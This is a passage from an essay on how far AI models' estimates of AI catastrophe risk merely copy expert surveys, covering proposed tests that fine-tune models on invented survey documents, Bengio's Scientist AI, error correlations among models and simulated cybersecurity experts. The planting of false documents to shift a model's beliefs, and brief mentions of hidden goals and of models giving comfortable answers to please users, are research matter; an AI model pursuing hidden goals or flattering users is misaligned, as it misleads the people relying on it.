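The researcher can check whether the model has learned the new figure only as an isolated fact by asking it to predict the median of the *next* survey. If the prediction rises towards 30% but the model's own estimate stays near 10%, the model can use the new figure but doesn't base its own estimate on it. If neither moves, the test has failed. Even the first result wouldn't prove that the original 10% was a judgement, since thousands of mentions of the older figures may outweigh one new survey.

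A positive effect could reflect sensible deference rather than mindless copying, as could a high index for a figure in the prompt. Two more sets of training documents could help distinguish the two. One would attribute the 30% to a dozen conference visitors, and the other would report that the organisers had withdrawn the result because of a coding error. A model that judges the risk should barely change its estimate after training on either set.

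Existing research gives some reason to expect models to do badly on this test. When Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none, models absorbed the claims equally well. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) did find that a model absorbed more from a reliable source, but earlier training had shown that model which of two sources to trust. Models may learn to discount bad sources only if their training gives them a reason to.

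Training on false documents can also make a model worse at telling true from false beyond the claims in those documents. In the forum post, the gap between the 8-billion-parameter model's average scores for plainly true and plainly false statements fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78 after training on false claims. Two neutral datasets left the gap almost unchanged, although a mathematics dataset reduced it to 0.75. Sutradhar and Roger likewise found that models fine-tuned on one false claim became worse at telling real things from invented ones. Training the control group on an invented survey as well should make the damage similar in both groups.

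These studies filtered the training text, cut it off at a date or added false documents to it, but none of them measured an AI-risk estimate. Adding a false survey median would be the easiest of the three designs to try first, since it needs only an open-weight model and a few hundred dollars' worth of documents.

### Separating "someone said it" from "it is true"

All three designs measure copying in models trained to continue ordinary text, where "the risk is 5%" looks much the same in a research paper, a headline or a joke. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer and founder of the non-profit LawZero, wants to change how training text presents such claims. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called Scientist AI, designed mainly to prevent AI systems from developing hidden goals.

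Before training, a program would sort the text into two groups. It would record direct measurements, computed results and proven theorems as statements of fact, and nearly everything else as *communication acts*, records that a named source said something at a certain time and place. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio puts even the claims in scientific papers in the second group.

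The system must then estimate whether each claim is true. For every record of the form "A wrote X", training adds an unobserved variable, "X is true", as one possible explanation of why A wrote it. Starting from a broad prior, the system learns to give these variables probabilities that fit all the records together. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of entering "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and getting back a probability of 0.05.

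The training data would then include the 2023 survey as a record of what 1,321 researchers wrote in answer to a particular question. The civil servant could ask for the probability that the next survey's median will be above 5%, and separately for the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. A chatbot may answer both with the same stored number. The proposed system would treat them as different statements, since the first is about what people will write and the second is about what will happen.

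Repetition should also matter less. A thousand headlines about the 5% median all come from one survey, so together they should count for little more than the survey itself. Training also wouldn't reward the system for pleasing users, so it would be less likely to give a comfortable answer between complacency and alarm.

This is still only a design. Bengio and colleagues state what the sorting program must achieve but don't provide one, and they intend to train the system from scratch instead of adapting an existing language model. A smaller step in the same direction already works to some extent. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) describes adding document identifiers to training text so that a model can later name the source of information it learned. That might reveal where a model learned "5%", but not whether it used the figure for its own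 estimate.

AI risk would be an especially hard subject for Scientist AI. The system would learn to judge truth mainly from measurements and proofs, but nobody has measured an AI catastrophe, and most text about the risk consists of people's claims. Bengio and colleagues assume that the skill will carry over to such subjects, and say the assumption needs experimental testing. Their argument for accuracy also covers only statements that are definitely true or false, so it applies to human extinction but might not apply to "severe disempowerment".

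Even a system that worked as intended would give the surveys some weight, so the civil servant could still count the same opinions twice. But every record would include its source, so a developer could delete the survey records and the news reports about them without searching for stray percentages. The developer could then retrain the system and compare its answers before and after.

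## How much a model's answer adds to the surveys

Suppose a model answers 10%, and tests put its copying weight at 0.5, meaning that half of its answer, in log-odds, comes from the 2023 survey's median of 5%. The civil servant already has the survey and must decide how much the model's answer should change their own estimate.

### Counting the same opinions twice

The obvious approach is to average the two numbers. On the log-odds scale, the average of 5% and 10% is 7.1%. The civil servant may think this gives the researchers and the model equal weight. But half of the model's answer is the researchers' median again, so the researchers get three-quarters of the weight and the model's own judgement gets a quarter. For any copying weight w, the survey's share of such an average is

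(1 + w) / 2

which is 50% when w is 0 and 90% when w is 0.8. Adding more models doesn't help much. If the civil servant averages the survey with five models that each have a copying weight of 0.5, the survey looks like one voice in six but gets 58% of the weight.

In this example, the 10% the model reported was already the average, on the log-odds scale, of the survey's 5% and the model's own judgement of 19%. A civil servant who wants to weight the two equally should use the 10% unchanged.

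That correction requires knowing both w and the copied figure. Even if tests narrowed w to between 0.3 and 0.7, the model's own judgement could be anywhere from 13% to 39% if it copied the median of 5%, or from 3% to 8% if it copied the mean of 16.2%. Without knowing which figure it copied, the civil servant couldn't tell whether to adjust the 10% up or down. When the copying weight is high or unknown, it is safer to use the survey figure and ignore the model's. When the weight is near zero, the answer is a separate opinion, and its value depends on how accurate the model is and whether it makes the same mistakes as the experts.

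### When a second opinion counts

Philosophers have long debated the same problem with human experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, criticises the idea that a novice should side with whichever group of experts is larger. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, quotes Thomas Kelly's remark that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence", and gives the example of a student who cheats in a logic exam by looking at the answers of three equally able classmates. Anna has one answer, while Beth and Chad have the other. The majority favours Beth and Chad's answer, unless the student saw Chad copy from Beth.

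Bayes' rule explains why. Once the civil servant has read the survey, a model's answer of 10% is further evidence of a high risk only if this ratio is above 1:

P(model answers 10%, given the survey, if the risk is high) / P(model answers 10%, given the survey, if the risk is low)

A model that repeats the survey would give the same answer in both cases, so the ratio is exactly 1.

Some philosophers think this dismisses copied opinions too quickly. Jennifer Lackey, whose objection Barnett discusses, points out that Chad might have checked Beth's working, or made sure she was good at logic before copying her. His agreement would then be some evidence that Beth is right. Coady also denies, in *When experts disagree*, that the principle behind Goldman's argument is true in general. A model that relied on the 2023 survey because it had examined the survey's methods would likewise add a little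 support. There is little sign that models do this. In Slocum and colleagues' false-fact experiments, models absorbed claims equally well whatever institutions the documents cited.

Barnett proposes that one opinion depends completely on another if knowing the second lets you predict the first with certainty. The civil servant can apply a looser version of this test. Kauk's 241 models gave such similar answers that anyone who has read the study can roughly predict the next model's answer, so another answer of 10% adds little information. An answer of 40% would add more, though it might be wrong.

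Opinions can also depend on each other when nobody has copied. In another of Barnett's examples, Dawn judges a chicken to be female from its head movements, while millions of other people judge it to be male from its strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. The millions of judgments together are no stronger evidence than Dawn's, because they all rely on one method and will all be wrong about the same chickens. Language models that learned from much the same text may be in a similar position, even if none has memorised a survey.

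### How many opinions several models are worth

Statisticians have a formula for this. Suppose n forecasters make errors with the same variance, σ², and the errors of any two have correlation r. The variance of the sum of their errors is made up of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average error:

σ² · [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

The average of m forecasters with independent errors would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number* of independent opinions:

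m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Every forecaster counts in full when r is 0, and all of them together count as one when r is 1. As n grows, m approaches 1/r but never exceeds it.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, May 2026) measured r for three models. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities for 568 already settled yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Each error was the model's probability minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The correlations between the models' errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74 for the three pairs, an average of 0.77. Leaving out 154 questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training changed the average only to 0.78.

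Three such models therefore count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2 independent opinions. Spiro's paper gives 1.3 for three models, but that is the upper limit for any number of models at this correlation. The table compares these results with those for two lower correlations.

| Correlation between errors | Three forecasters count as | Ten count as | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, within the range Spiro cites for people | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
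| 0.56, three newer models judging answers | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 0.77, Spiro's three models | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The formula leaves out any bias that all the forecasters share, which makes averaging look more useful than it is. Spiro's models all overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points, and averaging their forecasts does not remove that bias.

A correlation of 0.77 doesn't show that the models copied anything. Two people who each work out that a coin is fair will both say 50%, and their errors will be identical on every toss. Some of the correlation in Spiro's data arises the same way, since good forecasters working alone would also make similar errors when an outcome is unlucky. The range for people, 0.1 to 0.3, comes from earlier research rather than the same 568 questions, so the gap between people and models may be smaller than it looks.

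### From a correlation to a weight

For the civil servant, the most important correlation is between a model's errors and the experts' errors, and it may well be high. Spiro found that before ChatGPT came out, human forecasters on Metaculus overestimated in much the same subject areas as the models did later (correlation 0.87). That comparison used only five subject areas, but it fits the idea that models learn people's biases along with their knowledge.

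Let k be the model's typical error divided by the experts' typical error, and assume that neither is biased. The weight on the model that makes the combined estimate most accurate is

(1 − rk) / (1 + k² − 2rk)

If r is 0.77 and the model is as accurate as the experts, it should get half the weight, but including it reduces the typical error by only 6%. Its weight falls to 13% if its errors are 20% larger than the experts', and to zero if they are 30% larger. A model that is moderately worse than the experts and makes mostly the same mistakes is therefore not worth averaging in.

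Nobody can measure r or k for extinction. The short-term questions in the LEAP survey, such as the one about cybercrime losses, could provide a rough guide once their outcomes are known.

### AI risk and newer models

The correlation between models could be higher for AI risk than for Metaculus questions, because a few well-known estimates dominate writing on the subject and no outcome will reveal a shared mistake in time for developers to correct it. But the wide spread of answers in the Opper poll that ruled out expert estimates suggests the correlation could be lower when models can't use those estimates.

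Spiro's three models are also old. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as only 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models had a correlation of 0.21 and counted as 3.5. The newer models made fewer errors than the small ones, but their errors overlapped more. Because the two studies used different tasks, the difference between 0.56 and 0.77 doesn't show that newer models are more independent.

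Other studies have found shared errors on questions of fact. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Asking one model many times is even less useful. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 small models to questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. They split each error into a part that a model repeats in every answer to the question and a part that varies between answers. Averaging removes only the part that varies, and the repeated part accounted for about 90% of the variance. Teams of 30 copies of one model typically had errors just 1.7% smaller than a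 single copy's. Three rounds of debate reduced the disagreement within a team by 93% but did not change the repeated error. If models in a staged debate about p(doom) converge on 10%, their agreement is therefore only weak evidence for that number.

The choice of models can make some difference. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the best combination of five forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model, but leaving it out made the combination about 1.7 points worse, compared with less than 0.1 for GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. Its forecasts were less similar to the others, so they offset more of the other models' mistakes. Adding weak models can increase diversity but reduce accuracy. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, six leading models and five small ones were equivalent to 3.8 independent judges,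 but their majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of just GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

Kauk warns that AI systems may convey a consensus on AI risk that doesn't exist among people. As a rough estimate, at a correlation of 0.77, the effective number of opinions among all 241 models would be 1.3, so a briefing that reported "241 models agree" would badly mislead its readers.

### The case for deferring to experts

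A sensible forecaster who knows little about a subject starts from what the experts think. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you should probably become less confident when you learn that many of your equals or superiors disagree with you. If a model's own reasoning led to an estimate of 40% and it then encountered a median estimate of 5% from researchers, there would be good reason for it to lower its estimate.

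The argument is stronger for questions without feedback. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether a forecast was good, and can learn when to trust their own reasoning. Nobody can do this with forecasts of human extinction, so a model's independent estimate could be very wrong without anyone noticing, and asking for one might produce a worse number.

A made-up case shows how much deference can help. Suppose the survey's error has a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, the model's own judgement has an error with a standard deviation of 2, and the two errors are independent. The most accurate mixture gives the survey 80% of the weight and has an error of 0.89. A model with a copying weight of 0.8 would then give a better answer than either the survey or its own judgement, so someone who could read only one number should choose the mixed answer.

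The civil servant has already read the survey, so only the model's own judgement is new to them. If they had that judgement separately, they could combine it with the survey themselves. But if they mistake the mixed answer for a fresh opinion and average it with the survey, the survey's share of the result rises from 80% to 90%, and some of the benefit is lost. Deference does no harm here as long as the model discloses it and someone has measured its size. Hinton meets the first condition by giving his own estimate alongside his adjusted one.

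A model that imitates experts might even outperform them. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) argues that a model that predicts human judgements well must contain some of the knowledge people use without being aware of it, and that others could put it to new uses. The essay found little evidence at the time that models had surpassed people in this way, partly because many tests treat human answers as the truth and so can't detect a model that does better. Comparing a model's answers with extinction surveys has the same limitation.

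Deference also assumes that experts judge AI risk well, which nobody has shown. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares forecasts on a related question with the result of a randomised trial, which tested whether language models help people with laboratory tasks that matter for biological weapons. The median forecast of how much the models would help was 27%, and the result was 5%. Superforecasters came closer than specialists in biosecurity and virology.

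This trial makes it harder to say which experts a model should defer to, though one trial doesn't prove that AI researchers are bad at estimating extinction risk. The AI experts' median in the 2022 tournament was about eight times the superforecasters', so the choice of group matters more than most of the corrections discussed above. A model that follows the researchers without disclosing it makes that choice for the reader. The experts' unproven skill is no reason to trust the model, because the model's skill at this is equally unproven.

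### A close match in cybersecurity

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the 2025 study of simulated experts, shows what readers can and can't conclude when a model's estimates closely match those of human experts. The team turned to language models because few people are expert in both AI and a particular kind of risk, as Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. The team invited 43 cybersecurity specialists to estimate how AI would change ransomware attacks on smaller businesses, and nine accepted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then played five specialists with different backgrounds and estimated the same quantities.

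The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, were often lower than the humans', by up to 70%. This matters because the total risk is a product:

risk = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per attack

If the model's estimate of the chance of success matched the human experts' exactly, but its figures for the three other quantities were each half of theirs, its total would be an eighth of theirs. In the study, the experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the model's.

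The model also made a mistake in logic. The team told it to assume an AI system that could do every task up to a given difficulty, so its risk estimates should never have fallen as the difficulty rose, but for some parts of the attack they did. One of the human experts also made a mistake, giving a figure that was a third of the starting value for an attacker without AI.

Those starting values could explain much of the agreement on probabilities, since the model and the humans both received them. A useful control would be a simple rule that repeats the starting value or raises it by a fixed amount. If the rule's estimates also came within 6% of the human experts' estimates, the model's match with the experts would not be evidence that it knows about cybersecurity.

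Lorenz and Fritz found another shared error when they repeated the ransomware study with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. The briefing listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 from those who do. The two models, which come from different companies, misread a question about the payment in the same way. In each model's panel, four of the five simulated experts started from the two figures multiplied together. After the team reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6% of the human median at every level of AI capability.

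The match in the original study is fair evidence that a model can predict what specialists would say when it has a starting value. It doesn't show that the specialists were right, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on actual harm from AI to check such estimates against. The team also used simulated experts for eight other kinds of attack where it had no human panel, which is a sensible use of imitation because there were no human estimates to count twice. A model that agrees with the nine specialists adds little for someone who already has their estimates. The model's lower estimates for the quantities could add more, but only if someone finds a reason to think they are more accurate.

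### What to report with the number

Anyone who publishes a model's estimate of AI risk should give readers enough information to judge how much of it is new. The entries in the last column are invented.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The full prompt, including any list of causes | The 2023 survey's general question, with no list |
| Model | Version, knowledge cutoff, date, reasoning setting and number of sessions | Model X, cutoff March 2026, asked on 1 December 2026, medium reasoning, 20 sessions |
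| Web access | On or off, and any pages the model read | Off |
| Recall | The figures the model gave for known surveys in separate sessions, including wrong ones | Gave the 2023 median as 10% in 14 of 20 sessions |
| Anchoring index | One for a survey figure and one for an irrelevant number | 0.30 and 0.05 |
| Held-out results | Error on surveys published after the cutoff, beside the error from repeating an older figure | 0.9 and 1.1 in log-odds |
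| Label | "Summary of expert opinion" or "model's own estimate" | Summary of expert opinion |

Kauk's study already meets the first part of this standard, on wording, settings and web access, so a reader can repeat the measurement. Because it has no recall test, anchoring index or held-out results, though, the reader can't tell what the 10% consists of.

A model's answer should be labelled "summary of expert opinion" by default. It should be labelled "model's own estimate" only if it passes the changed-fact test and the model's answers differ from its predictions of what experts would say on at least some questions. In the invented example, the model recalled the survey's median as 10%, but the correct figure was 5%. If the model also answered 10%, the civil servant should quote the correct median directly from the survey and leave the model's answer out of the average.
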